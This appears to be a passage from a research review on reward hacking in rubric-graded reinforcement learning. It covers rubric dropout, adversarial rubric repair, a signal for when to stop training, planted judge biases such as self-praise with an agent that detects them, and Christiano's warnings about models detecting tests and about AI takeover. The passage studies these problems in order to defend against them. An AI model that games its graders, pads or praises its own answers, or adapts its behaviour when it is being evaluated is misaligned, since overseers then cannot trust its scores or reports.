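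Dropping about half of the criteria raised that model's average over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. Across all models, the largest gains were 7 points in science and 3 in medicine. However, the first model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop training, since stopping the ordinary run at its peak of 67.5% would have produced a better model than using dropout and continuing to train.

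Rubrics often contain several criteria that express the same requirement, which weakens random dropout. If three criteria overlap this way and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which further improved the scores the stronger judge gave at every model size.

They also tested a method that gives extra weight to criteria on which the attempts differ most. In medicine, this did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with a late average of 27.0% against 28.2%. This raises doubts about DR Tulu's method, which keeps the criteria with the most varied scores for much the same reason. DR Tulu also keeps adding new criteria, including penalties, which may offset the risk, but neither team tested this.

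A developer can also look for loopholes in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent attacks a rubric and another repairs it. The attacker writes a response designed to get full marks despite a serious defect. For example, if a rubric checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France, a response that also places Paris in Asia will get full marks. If the verifier awards full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, the repair agent revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. This continues for up to seven rounds.

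The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad responses. The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

Models trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some margins were tiny. They kept their lead when the benchmarks adjusted for length and formatting, which is indirect evidence that they gamed the rubric less. Like any test with planted faults, the method covers only the defects the attacker tries.

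### Noticing when gaming begins

The training score can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising. A stronger judge can, but running one throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. At intervals, the model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The team then calculates how probable the model finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

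gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same response without the rubric as it would with it. In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. In three medical runs with models of different sizes, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with up to 1.81 points for stopping at the training verifier's highest score.

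This signal measures how far the model has internalized the rubric, so it does not reveal flaws in the rubric itself. If the rubric rewards padding, the gap can keep closing while the answers get worse.

In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the medical panel when its instructions included the rubric. After training with the weak verifier, it never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. The model could already meet most of the criteria when it was shown them, so much of its progress may have come from learning what graders tend to look for. This isn't necessarily gaming, since human analysts also learn what their clients expect.

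To test methods of detection, researchers need to know when gaming really began, which is hard to establish in an ordinary training run. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting a known bias in the judge. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

reward = normal rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

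where the bonus is 1 if an answer has a particular irrelevant feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, a fixed format, and self-praise. The team tried each on two sets of tasks and dated the start of gaming to the point where the bonus was raising rewards noticeably and the feature was common among high-scoring answers.

Gaming appeared in six of the eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the gamed feature was already associated with good answers early in training. Self-praise was more common in bad answers at first, and gaming through self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear. A developer who checks only the first few hundred steps could therefore miss it.

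Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered a model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. Such damage could go undetected on another benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, a model that had learned to praise itself on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for one trained without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also favored some of the habits.

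They then built an AI agent that reads training logs and looks for the start of gaming. It could see the tasks, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. By comparing early answers with late ones, it found gaming in all six runs, and its estimate of when gaming began was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. General coding agents also found gaming in every run but were usually less accurate about when it started. Because all six runs contained gaming, these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features are also easier to spot than a gradual loss of accuracy.

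### Do better benchmark scores answer the critics?

The main evidence for training on rubrics comes from benchmarks that weren't used in training. DR Tulu improved on all four of its long-answer benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues trained one model both to write reports and to choose the criteria for grading them, using a reward that multiplies a report's validity by its other scores. The model's overall score on DeepResearch Bench rose by 2.5 to 5.0 points in four set-ups, whereas standard GRPO lowered the score in three of the four. Readability fell in all four, which they attribute to denser analysis and more citations.

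Zhu and colleagues also found that an evaluator can game its own reward. Their system rewarded the evaluator for choosing criteria that led to consistent conclusions across reports. When they stopped training the report writer and trained only the evaluator, citation quality fell sharply. They attribute this to the evaluator learning to set superficial criteria, which produced consistent text and discouraged citations.

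A higher score on a separate benchmark is weaker evidence of better answers if that benchmark also uses rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues' training with the strong verifier didn't use HealthBench's criteria, yet it raised the medical model's HealthBench score from about 0.21 to 0.31. But when the panel judged without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers in 57% of 718 HealthBench comparisons. So the training carried over to criteria written by other people but didn't make the answers better overall in the panel's view. The original model's lead was much smaller than on questions from the training collection, and many readers might have judged the two versions about equal.

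Critics worry about what the same kind of training will do to far more capable systems. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that his warning is based on how models are trained. Training rewards them for high scores rather than for helping people, and they are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they predict the evaluator wants.

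The experiments support the first step of this argument, because models learned habits that raised their grades and made their answers worse, even with a good verifier. But these were small models that became wordy or praised themselves, and ordinary reinforcement of whatever scored well is enough to explain that. None of the experiments showed a model recognizing a test or pursuing a goal of its own. The experiments are therefore weak evidence for or against a takeover.

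Better graders helped in these experiments. This is consistent with an interview summarized in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), in which Christiano said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. Grading becomes harder later. Each research team could check a small model with much more capable judges, but a company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use as a judge. It would have to rely on weaker judges, copies of the same model, or people, and any of them may miss the errors that training has made more common.

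This matters especially for AI-written safety research. According to Patel, Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves. People would then have to decide whether to trust the reports those systems write. A rubric for such a report might give credit for testing a model for deception, describing the method and listing the limitations. A report could meet all three criteria even if its test was too easy to reveal any deception. If developers train systems on this rubric, they may get longer reports with more tests and caveats but no better evidence that the model is safe.

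A reported flaw, like a security hole, is much easier to confirm than a claim that there are no flaws. A developer could therefore reward a research system for finding flaws that other people can reproduce, such as a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards. This would make it harder for the system to earn credit through persuasive writing. It wouldn't help with a report that concludes a model has no hidden goals, and if that conclusion were wrong, people might not discover the mistake until they were already relying on the model.
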